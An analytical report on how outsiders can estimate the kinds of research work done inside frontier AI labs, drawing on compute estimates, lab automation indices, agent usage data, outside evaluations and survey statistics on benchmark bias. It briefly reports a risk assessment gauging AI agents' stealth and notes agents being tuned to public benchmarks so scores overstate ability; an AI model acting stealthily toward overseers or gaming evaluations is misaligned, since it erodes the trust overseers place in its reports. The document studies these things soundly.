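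The other method multiplies the number of chips by the speed each one achieves and by the length of the run. Chips in a large cluster never reach their advertised speed, so the estimator has to assume a utilisation rate. Denain and Wu assumed that pre-training achieved between 15% and 35% of the chips' maximum speed, and reinforcement learning considerably less.

Meta disclosed enough about OPT-175B to compare the two methods. Zhang and colleagues gave it as many parameters as GPT-3 and planned to train it on the same number of tokens, 300 billion, so the first method gives the same result as for GPT-3, about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. The hardware method gives about 7.1 × 10²³ operations, based on 992 GPUs that each reached up to 147 trillion operations a second and a training time of 56 days by one account.

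The Lockwood page gives a total of 4.3 × 10²³, taken from Meta's records, so the token method is about 27% too low and the hardware method about 64% too high. The hardware estimate is too high largely because the cluster was stopped for so much of the period. By the page's calculation, the GPUs did useful work only about 52% to 59% of the time. The token estimate may be too low partly because the team repeated some training after going back to earlier checkpoints. Both estimates are still close enough to show what class of model this was.

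Estimates for closed models are much less certain. OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI estimated the size of the training cluster from sources that included satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It arrived at 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives about $130 million, and the high figures give about $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably well inside that range, because the three figures are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

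Post-training is even harder to estimate. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the underlying model. The newest job postings concentrate on post-training, the stage outsiders know least about.

Outsiders can also learn little from a model's training compute about how much research went into it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that OpenAI's training compute fell between those two models, even though its research budget was growing.

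The table lists the main kinds of work and the evidence for each. Abandoned ideas leave the least evidence, and outsiders see experiments mostly as part of a spending total.

| Type of work | Job postings | GPT-4 credits (2023) | Logs and candid reports | Spending and compute estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on design and settings | Included in research roles, with few details | 15 names under optimisation and architecture | Some results; few of the failures | Part of the roughly 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute spent outside final runs |
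| Collecting and cleaning data | Labelling roles at xAI; other labs mostly outsource | 36 names in pre-training, 39 in post-training | Sources dropped, rules for cleaning text | Artificial data included with experiments |
| Keeping a large run going | Chip and data-centre roles | 24 names, plus groups for hardware and software | The fullest evidence, mostly from Meta and small developers | Downtime makes hardware-based estimates too high |
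| Building reinforcement learning environments | Dedicated teams at Anthropic and OpenAI | No group of its own | Very little | Very wide range for compute used in reasoning training |
| Testing and risk assessment | Little detail | 18 work groups | Mostly in system cards | No separate figure |
| Abandoned ideas | None | Almost none | Two described for DeepSeek-R1 | Included in the total, but impossible to identify |

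## What labs report about their own work

Job postings, credits and training logs show what kinds of work go into a frontier model, but not in what proportions. Labs could work out the proportions from their own records, and since late 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have published some figures drawn from such records. The companies wanted to show how much of their research AI now does. To measure that, they had to define and sort the work, so the figures also give outsiders a partial view of the research itself.

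### How Anthropic rates its own work

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how independently its model Claude works across the company's AI R&D. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the index alongside measurements of the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. Anthropic took the index's levels from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026).

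| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of a task | Mostly drive the work and review all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Large parts of a task, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
| 4, leads | Most of a task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
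| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude worked at level 4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. At least 64% was therefore at level 3, where people still make the decisions.

Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal documents, and its own models made the ratings. Such records capture work that people write about, such as bugs a team discusses in Slack, but miss decisions made in person, such as a research direction two people settle over lunch. A model might also overrate work done by its own family of models, or miss corrections that a person made without writing them down. Anthropic plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor the index, and they might catch such errors.

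The jump from under 1% to 26% is also hard to interpret, because the share of tasks above a threshold can change much faster than the ability behind it. Suppose a rater scores 100 tasks to one decimal place and rounds each score to the nearest level. If 26 tasks go from 3.4 to 3.6, the share at level 4 rises from 0% to 26%, although Claude has become only slightly more independent. The share also depends on how tasks are counted. If every task counts equally, fixing a small bug affects the share as much as redesigning a training system.

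Epoch AI also listed more than 60 tasks that make up AI research, in six categories that follow the research cycle: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running them, analysing the results, and communicating findings. The running category, for example, covers watching training runs and fixing problems, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping models working for customers.

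Epoch AI compiled this list from published literature and brainstorming, then asked lab researchers to correct it, so it is an informed guess by outsiders. Epoch AI did not divide the tasks into pre-training and post-training, because work such as writing code for experiments would appear under both. This makes the list tidier, but a lab using it can report how much code its agents write without revealing which stage of training the code is for.

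By Anthropic's figures, safety work used about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, and about 12% of the compute for R&D driven by AI. According to Carlini, safety is the research that Anthropic publishes, so the most visible part of its work may use only a small part of its compute. The figures cover a single week, which may not be typical. Safety's share of staff time could also be much larger, since studying a finished model usually takes fewer chips than training one.

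### Asking the staff

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, conducted 53 interviews and examined internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked employees to place their role on a five-point scale from "all research" to "all engineering". It also asked what percentage of their work had involved AI tools 12 months earlier, in bands of 20 points, so someone whose use had grown from 21% to 39% would have stayed in the same band. The first question asked for the respondent's name, so employees were telling their employer how much they used its main product. Some probably gave rosier answers than they would have anonymously.

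Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic* reports that debugging was the most common use of Claude, at 55%. In the Claude Code records, new features grew from about 14% to about 37% of use between February and August 2025, and designing or planning code grew from 1% to about 10%. Staff were not necessarily spending more time on new features, because the records contain only the work they gave Claude, and they may have started giving it work they used to do by hand.

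In June 2026 Anthropic returned to the subject in *When AI builds itself*, which argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the labs. It divided the work of building a frontier model into two broad categories, engineering and research, and counted writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering. According to gentic.news, people still had the advantage in research judgement, such as choosing which problems matter and recognising a dead end.

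Anthropic tested part of that judgement by comparing the next step a model proposed in a research session with the one a person had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a narrower skill than choosing a research programme, because the person has already chosen the problem and done the earlier steps. The test shows that Anthropic keeps records of researchers' intermediate decisions, which published papers usually leave out.

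Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. This figure deserves little weight. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to surveys like this. People can estimate fairly well which tasks they use AI for, but they cannot observe how long those tasks would have taken without it.

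### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) classifies the company's researchers' use of AI by sorting the tokens that coding agents produced for its research organisation between January and August 2026 into Epoch AI's six categories. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the tokens.

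Tokens are an odd unit for measuring work. An agent may write 100,000 tokens while repairing a data loader, whereas a manager can cancel a project in one sentence and change what 20 people do for months. OpenAI's figures therefore show what researchers delegate, weighted by how much text it takes, rather than how they spend their own time.

OpenAI gives better evidence about researchers getting stuck on internal systems. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding its sessions. Posts to a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers must have had such problems often for several teams to offer regular help, which is consistent with public training logs.

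OpenAI describes research as a chain of steps in which researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and work successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others.

By mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of agent computing a day at the prices customers pay. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been below that of the staff. OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure builders as researchers, and it counts an hour of agent time the same whether the agent solves the problem or makes no progress.

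OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need for them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. This makes OpenAI's announcement in the same publication that it had built an "automated research intern" sound less impressive. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but does not say that it can do them without help.

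The success rates leave out sessions whose outcome the classifier found uncertain, which probably makes agents look more successful than they are. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks. Sixty have a clear outcome, such as code that passes its tests, and agents succeed at 48 of them. The other 40 are open-ended and get left out, and agents succeed at only 12. The published rate would be 80%, but the true rate would be 60%. The measure is therefore least informative about open-ended tasks, which are also the most like research.

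Another passage lets outsiders estimate how OpenAI divided some of its compute. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra after finding signs of critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that the other models started with about 2.9 times as much compute as Astra-class models, so Astra-class models were initially using about a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute that OpenAI analysed.

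OpenAI had restricted its training systems in July after the attack on Hugging Face, and most of the Astra-class compute before 7 August went to testing safety and security improvements, so the flagship's share may well be higher in an ordinary month. The estimate still suggests that research compute can be spread over many models, including some that outsiders may never hear about.

### Tests made from past work, and a list of 300 projects

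OpenAI's system cards come closer to showing individual tasks, because OpenAI bases some of its tests on its employees' work. One set uses pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. OpenAI restores the code to its state before an employee's change, describes the change to the model, and checks the result with tests the model cannot see. In its April 2025 card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that o3 completed 44% of these tasks.

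OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes a harder set of problems, made from 20 research and engineering bottlenecks that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The model receives code and records from the affected work and has to explain what went wrong, such as a subtle bug, an unexpected loss of performance or a strange measurement during training. GPT-5 solved hardly any of the problems.

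Part of this gap comes from how OpenAI chose the tasks. The first test uses pull requests that someone can describe in advance and software can check, which favours tidy, finished work. The second uses problems that each held up a team of experts. An average score on either test would therefore be a poor estimate of how a model would do on a typical day's work. The problems in the second test are still valuable evidence that hard debugging delayed some of OpenAI's major projects.

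In December 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a rare hint of how much work there is to sample. He said on the Core Memory podcast that he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, regularly ranked the company's roughly 300 research projects.

A project is much bigger than a task, and could occupy one person for a month or 40 people for a year. Chen's figure also covers only projects large enough to reach the leadership's list. But even a rough calculation shows how small the samples are. If each of the 300 projects ran into one serious bottleneck a month, OpenAI would have 3,600 a year, and its test contains 20. Spreading the roughly $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside final training runs in 2024 over 300 projects gives $15 million each. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the budget and the number of projects come from different years, and the leaders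 rank projects in order to fund them unequally.

### What outsiders with access found

Evaluators who work inside a company can check its claims against its records, although the company may limit what they publish. The broadest exercise of this kind was METR's May 2026 risk assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four participating companies answered METR's questionnaire and gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought.

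METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) states that agents carried out significant engineering work at the companies. When progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting existing software, finding security vulnerabilities or making code faster, they completed projects that would have taken human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

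The list includes stealth because METR was assessing risk, not compiling an inventory of research work. Its findings still suggest a useful way to divide that work, by how easily someone can check the result. A faster program is easy to recognise, but a researcher may not know for months whether an idea for a new training method was worth pursuing.

METR then studied Anthropic alone in much greater depth. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its central estimate that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would show what outsiders want to know, namely which kinds of work limit progress.

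METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, a detailed description of how a lab works is valuable to competitors even without the recipe for any particular model.

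More access would not settle everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about what it meant. They also drew different conclusions from shared material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

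Interviews take fewer resources than embedded evaluations and can cover work that involves no AI. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Epoch AI asked eight researchers to describe their work, because test designers had been choosing tasks that "intuitively seem relevant" to AI research. The researchers described forming hypotheses, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results, with a lot of coding and debugging along the way. Most expected engineering to be automated before the rest. Eight people cannot represent a whole industry, and they spoke before agents took over much of the coding.

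This kind of evidence still depends mostly on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls these voluntary releases "patchy" and recommends collecting indicators more systematically.

### Where the classifications agree

| Evidence | What it counts | Who sorted or judged it | Finding about the mix of work |
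|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index, 2026 | Work recorded in Slack and internal documents | Anthropic's own models | AI collaborates on or leads over 90% |
| Anthropic's staff study, 2025 | Survey answers, interviews and Claude Code use | Staff and Anthropic's researchers | Debugging the most common use |
| OpenAI's agent figures, 2026 | Tokens that coding agents produced | OpenAI, using Epoch AI's categories | Code the largest category in January; planning tiny |
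| OpenAI's system card tests, 2025 | Past pull requests and bottlenecks | OpenAI staff chose the tasks | Some serious delays came from hidden faults |
| METR's risk assessment, 2026 | What internal agents could do | METR | Agents strong where checking is cheap |
| Epoch AI's interviews, 2024 | Researchers' descriptions of their work | Researchers and Epoch AI | Much coding and debugging |

All of these sources distinguish in some way between choosing what to do and carrying it out. They agree that carrying it out involves a great deal of coding, debugging and looking after experiments, and that AI does more of this work than of the choosing. The agreement is more convincing because METR's findings and the interviews did not come from the companies.

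The sources are not fully independent, however. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on Epoch AI's framework, which Epoch AI based on earlier literature. Apart from the interviews and the tests made from past work, this evidence mostly covers tasks that staff give to AI and includes little about the work they keep for themselves, such as arguing over which of two training runs should get the chips.

None of the sources gives the hours people spend on each kind of work, and those hours are changing. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. For example, a researcher might have spent a 40-hour week on 20 hours of building, 10 of running experiments, 6 of analysis and 4 of deciding what to do next. If agents cut the time for building and running experiments by three-quarters, the same work would take 17.5 hours, and deciding what to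 do next would grow from 10% to 23% of the total, though it would still account for close to zero agent tokens.

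## What the visible tasks can say about the hidden ones

A benchmark of AI research skill built from public papers, open-source code and released training logs measures an AI system's success rate on visible tasks. The gap between this rate and the success rate on all the work inside frontier labs depends on how much of that work is visible and how much the hidden work differs from the visible work. Survey statisticians have long faced the same problem, because their lists of people and households are never complete.

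The University of Michigan's *Coverage error*, a glossary entry for survey researchers, explains that a list can leave out members of the population, include entries that don't belong, or contain several entries for one member. A benchmark made from AI papers could have all three faults. It would miss unpublished work, which is probably the biggest problem. It would also include academic projects that no frontier lab would take on, and count one technique three times if three papers describe it.

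The Census Bureau measures gaps in its American Community Survey by dividing the survey's estimate for a group by an independent estimate for the same group, according to its *Coverage Rates Definitions*. Nobody has an independent count of the tasks inside frontier labs, so an outsider also has to guess what share of them is visible.

### How large the error can be

An AI system's true success rate is an average of its rates on visible and hidden tasks, weighted by how much of the work each group makes up. Subtracting that average from the visible rate gives the benchmark's bias:

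bias = (1 − coverage) × (success rate on visible tasks − success rate on hidden tasks)

The bias is zero if the system does equally well on the visible and hidden tasks, even when few are visible, and it is small if nearly all the tasks are visible, no matter how badly the system does on the hidden ones.

In an invented example, visible tasks make up 20% of all the work, and an AI system solves 60% of them and 30% of the hidden tasks. Its success rate across all the work is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30%, or 36%. The score on a benchmark of only the visible tasks would be 24 points too high, which is 0.8 times the 30-point difference between the groups.

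Outsiders do not know the 30%, though. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Charles Manski (2026) explains what they can conclude without it. If the system fails every hidden task, its true rate is 0.2 × 60%, or 12%. If it solves every hidden task, its true rate is 12% plus 80%, or 92%. This range is always as wide as the hidden share of the work, here 80 points, so testing more visible tasks will not narrow it.

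Many researchers dislike ranges this wide. In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys with missing answers, but Cochran later played it down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski thinks researchers should accept a wide range if that is all their data and well-supported assumptions can justify. He calls the trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that deserve less belief. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of this branch of economics, recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range. For the invented system, that looks like this:

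| Assumption about the hidden tasks | Range for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12% to 92% |
| The system does no better on them than on visible tasks | 12% to 60% |
| It does no better on them, but at least half as well | 36% to 60% |
| It does exactly as well on them | 60% |

Quoting the benchmark score as the system's success rate on all AI research requires the assumption in the last row. Statisticians call it missing at random, meaning that whether a result is missing has nothing to do with what the result would have been. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. It is hard to defend for frontier labs, where reviewers decide what to publish partly based on whether publication would help a competitor.

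The second row could also be wrong. Published papers favour clever, tidy results, while much unpublished work is routine engineering with easily checked results, where METR found agents strongest. If the system solved 75% of the hidden tasks, its true rate would be 72%, 12 points above the benchmark score. The ranges also assume that coverage is 20%. If it could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the range without other assumptions widens to between 6% and 96%.

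### Why a bigger benchmark does not help

Adding more visible tasks to a benchmark can make a wrong score look more certain. With 100 randomly chosen visible tasks, the usual 95% margin of error around a score of 60% is about 10 points either way. With 10,000 tasks, it is about 1 point. A true rate of 36% would fall outside both ranges.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error in any sample average is exactly the product of three quantities:

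error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of results across the whole population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between a task being in the sample and the system solving it, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. A random sample keeps ρ close to zero. For the invented system, f is 0.2, so the middle term is 2. The standard deviation is 0.48 and ρ works out to 0.25, so the error is 24 points, as before.

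Meng also calculates how large a random sample would have to be to be as accurate as the biased one. When the biased sample is a fixed share f of a large population, the answer is approximately f / ((1 − f) × ρ²), which is four tasks for the invented system. Even if there were 100,000 visible tasks and outsiders tested the system on all of them, they would learn about as much about its overall success rate as from four tasks picked at random from all the work.

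A correlation of 0.25 is far higher than Meng expects in surveys, where he hopes even 0.1 never occurs in practice. But he estimates a correlation of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016, and even that makes answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Lab managers choose what to publish much more deliberately than voters choose whether to answer a poll, so the correlation could well be larger for research tasks.

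The problem also appeared during the pandemic. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes two very large surveys that overestimated uptake by double digits even though both had tried to limit selection bias. In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani defended one of the surveys, arguing that Meng's framework applies only to estimating a population average and doesn't account for errors in the recorded answers or for other goals that the survey served well.

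Their objection also applies to benchmarks. An outsider may care more about how fast AI systems are improving than about their exact success rates. If the invented system's predecessor solved 30% of visible tasks and 15% of hidden ones, its true rate was 18%. The benchmark score doubled from 30% to 60% and the true rate doubled from 18% to 36%, so the benchmark showed the correct proportional growth.

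This works only if the relation between visible and hidden tasks stays the same, and developers can easily change it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that developers adapt an agent to a public benchmark when they use its score to decide which changes to keep. The visible score can then rise faster than the hidden one.

### Adjusting for the type of work

Part of the gap between visible and hidden tasks may exist because they contain different mixes of work. An outsider can correct for that part by reweighting, which means measuring success separately on each type of work and then averaging the results in the proportions found inside the lab. The table shows another invented example.

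| Type of work | Success rate | Share of public tasks | Share of the lab's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with clear tests | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Running and analysing experiments | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Diagnosing hidden faults | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Average success rate | | 68% | 41% |

The system has not changed, but its average falls by 27 points because the lab does more of the work the system is bad at. The corrected figure depends on the assumptions that the outsider knows the lab's mix of work and that seen and unseen tasks of the same type are equally hard.

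Outsiders don't know a lab's mix of task types well. Job-posting shares and labs' own task categories give hints, but neither shows how much of the work belongs to each type. If the lab's mix were 30/30/40 instead of 20/30/50, the corrected rate would be 47%, and with 10/30/60 it would be 35%.

Reweighting also relies heavily on the types of task the benchmark has fewest of. If only ten of its 100 tasks involve diagnosing hidden faults, but those ten count for half of the corrected score, the margin of error grows to roughly 14 points either way. A type of work with no public examples can't be reweighted. If such types made up 10% of the lab's work, the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 47%, even if everything else in the calculation were right.

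The assumption of equal difficulty is harder to check. If 80% of the lab's work is hidden and the system does 10 points worse on hidden tasks of every type, the true rate would be 33%, not 41%, and outsiders could not detect the difference from the public data. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for biased samples, notes that the usual measure of precision after weighting accounts for uneven weights but not for any selection bias that remains. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) describes an example of remaining bias, a poll for the 2024 US presidential election that stayed biased even with a matched sample.

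Some statistical methods rely less on the weights. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines weighting with ratings predicted by an AI model. Estimates of this general kind can remain accurate if either the weights or the predictions are good. But both the weights and the predictions require some description of the untested cases, and outsiders have very little of that for lab work.

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix real problems in public software projects, and *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports results on newer tasks. The best system solved 22.96% of tasks from projects already used in SWE-bench and 18.89% of tasks from other projects, even though the latter were generally simpler. With this number of tasks, the four-point gap could be due to chance, but it suggests that familiarity with a project may matter as well as difficulty.

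SWE-Bench Pro bears more directly on the question because some of its tasks are private. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) describes 731 public tasks from open-source projects, 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale AI obtained from startups, and 858 more that Scale AI is keeping back to check for overfitting. In its announcement of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Scale AI reports that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the startup tasks, while GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. Chance in which tasks the team picked could explain Claude's drop but is unlikely to explain GPT-5's.

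If the invented system's score fell on hidden tasks in the same proportion as these two models' scores did, its true success rate would be between about 43% and 50%, compared with a benchmark score of 60%. This is only an illustration, since startup software isn't AI research. The scores also depend on how testers run the models. GPT-5's public score is 41.8% in Deng and colleagues' table, and Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists some entries with a limit of 50 turns and a capped cost and others with 250 turns and no cost cap. Anyone comparing public and private scores should check that both come from the same kind of run.

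These gaps may already be out of date. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The public score alone can't show how much of that rise would carry over to private code. OpenAI has also audited the benchmark for flawed tasks, which cause a kind of measurement error that Reinhart and Tibshirani say Meng's framework leaves out.

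### Open developers as stand-ins for closed labs

Outsiders who can't sample a closed lab's work can study a developer that publishes its own. The Allen Institute released the code, data and training logs for Olmo 3, so an outsider could estimate fairly closely how well an AI system would do on the institute's work. Deciding whether that work resembles OpenAI's is harder.

An outsider looking for a stand-in for a frontier lab has to choose between similar scale and fuller disclosure. Large developers such as DeepSeek release their weights and are closest to the frontier in scale, but they disclose only part of their work. The developers that disclose nearly everything train much smaller models.

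Manski describes a way to combine evidence from several groups when researchers assume that the groups have the same true rate. Suppose one lab publishes 40% of its work and an AI system solves 90% of the published tasks. The system's true rate for that lab lies between 36% and 96%. A second lab publishes half its work, and the system solves 30% of the published tasks, so its true rate there lies between 15% and 65%. If the system would do equally well on both labs' full workloads, its rate must lie in both ranges, so between 36% and 65%. This narrower range is only as credible as the claim that the labs do similar work.

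Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax all spent most of their research computing budgets on something other than final training runs. This similarity is mildly encouraging, but companies can divide their budgets in the same way and still run very different experiments.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns against treating two activities as the same because they share a name. His main example is legal work, where vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations (invented answers) because of how they had built them, and a later test found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. "Debugging a training run" could mislead in the same way. At a small developer and at a frontier lab, it may differ in several respects:

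- Scale. Some problems barely exist on small clusters. Meta's engineers built software to restart only the group of machines that failed, but a team with 500 GPUs has little reason to do this.
- Tooling. OpenAI's researchers hand so much work to agents that jobs a small team does by hand may take them almost no time, which changes the mix of work that remains.
- Private data. Labs can train on customers' conversations and on environments they commission from suppliers. Fully open developers can't publish such material, and most don't have it.
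- Long runs. The SmolLM3 team could afford to start again after finding a bug. Engineers on a run that costs $100 million may have to repair it while it continues.

An outsider can account for these differences in the estimate. Suppose an AI system solves 55% of a fully open developer's work, and a third of a closed lab's work has no counterpart there. If the system does equally well on the two-thirds that do match, its success rate at the closed lab is between 37% and 70%, depending on how it does on the unmatched third. Further study of the open developer would not narrow this range.

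### How similar the hidden work may be

Hidden work may closely resemble public work. Engineers move between companies and bring their habits with them, and most labs build on the same basic model design. Frontier labs' accounts of their work and small developers' training logs are both full of coding, debugging and looking after experiments. A secret technique may also differ from a published one only in its details. An engineer who tests a new learning-rate schedule does much the same job whether or not the company later publishes it, so the published and unpublished tasks might be equally hard for an AI system.

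This argument is strongest for well-defined engineering and weaker for deciding what to try next, which leaves few public traces. It also doesn't justify a particular numerical estimate. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that models' error rates often vary substantially even between closely related benchmarks.

The best evidence would be a random sample of a lab's real tasks. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough if the soup is well stirred, whatever the size of the pot. A random sample of 100 tasks would estimate a lab's overall success rate to within about 10 percentage points, however many thousands of tasks the lab has. An evaluator such as METR could score the tasks inside the company and publish only the success rate for each type of work. This would reveal far less than describing the tasks, though a lab might still object that its mix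 of work would show competitors its priorities.

A cheaper option is what *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls a private mirror. Testers repeat a benchmark's collection procedure with unreleased tasks, then run the same system on both sets. If the two scores were close for every type of work, outsiders could trust public benchmarks much more. A lower private score would be harder to interpret, because the private tasks might be more difficult or just less familiar to the model. Testers could try to separate these explanations by giving both sets to human researchers who had seen neither. Unfamiliarity might matter less inside a lab that has trained its own agents on its internal code.

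Meng explains that nobody can estimate the data defect correlation from the sample itself, because the sample contains only items that were included. Pollsters can calculate it after an election and use it to judge the next poll. For AI research, the nearest equivalent comes when a lab finally describes a technique it has used for some time, and without the lab's cooperation, outsiders can only wait for that. Testers could then turn the description into tasks, give them to models trained before its publication, and compare the results with scores on tasks that were already public. The comparison would still omit techniques that labs never describe.

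## How long techniques take to reach public papers

A lab may take months or years to describe a technique publicly. Outsiders can estimate the delay from only a handful of dated cases, and some of the dates are based on rumours. These cases probably understate the delay.

### Four dates

A lab first uses a technique internally, usually in an experiment or a training run, and may then release a product that uses it. At some point somebody publishes a description detailed enough for a competent team with enough chips to apply the technique without guessing the important steps. Independent replication happens when a team with no connection to the lab gets the same result.

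The publication delay is the time from a technique's first internal use to its first adequate public description. People often quote a different interval, such as the time between finishing a model and releasing it, so the same technique can seem to have taken either four or fourteen months to be published.

The four events can happen in a different order, and some may never happen. A lab may describe a technique before selling anything that uses it, or a rival may rediscover and publish a technique that its first user never explains. In the second case, the delay ends when the rival publishes, because outsiders can use the technique no matter who published it.

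Usually only insiders know when a technique was first used, so researchers tend to use the publication date instead. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, dated each innovation behind large language models by the earliest paper that introduced it. They then checked which innovations each of the ten largest publicly documented models used, based on the models' papers. This method treats the delay between first use and publication as zero for every technique. It also makes a lab that keeps its techniques secret look less inventive, because a rival that publishes first gets the credit. Cottier and colleagues found that these models used OpenAI's innovations about a third as often as Google's, and some of that gap may reflect what OpenAI chose not to publish.

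### The Chinchilla finding

DeepMind published its advice to increase model size and training text in equal proportion on 29 March 2022. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this. He talks to lab staff regularly, but he gives no source or date for the claim, so it counts as a rumour. He also doesn't say whether they had the full equations or only strongly suspected that their models needed more text.

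The rumour is plausible. The earlier advice to spend most extra compute on a bigger model came from a 2020 OpenAI paper. Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, later helped found Anthropic, so both companies had people well placed to notice the mistake.

*Is the scaling race finally on?*, which appeared about a week after DeepMind's paper, also offers some indirect evidence. It recalls its writer's prediction a year earlier that companies would soon build far larger models. Instead they had kept reproducing GPT-3, and nobody had published anything much bigger. The DeepMind paper seemed to explain why, but companies may simply have found larger models too expensive to run.

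If Chinchilla's finding was circulating before publication, it had not reached everyone. Google's PaLM, which came out a few days after Chinchilla, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. That is about 1.4 tokens per parameter, close to GPT-3's 1.7 and far below Chinchilla's 20, even though Google and DeepMind had the same parent company.

Delays of this length can occur without secrecy. DeepMind trained Gopher, the model that Chinchilla outperformed, in late 2020 and described it a year later, when the lab was still publishing freely. It takes time to run the experiments for a long paper and write it.

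Outside checks took longer still. *Chinchilla Scaling*, published by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues in April 2024, re-estimated the equation behind one of DeepMind's three methods. It found problems with the published fit, and its own version matched the data better and agreed with the other two methods. This supported DeepMind's main advice, but the replication was only partial because it re-analysed DeepMind's results without training new models.

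### GPT-4

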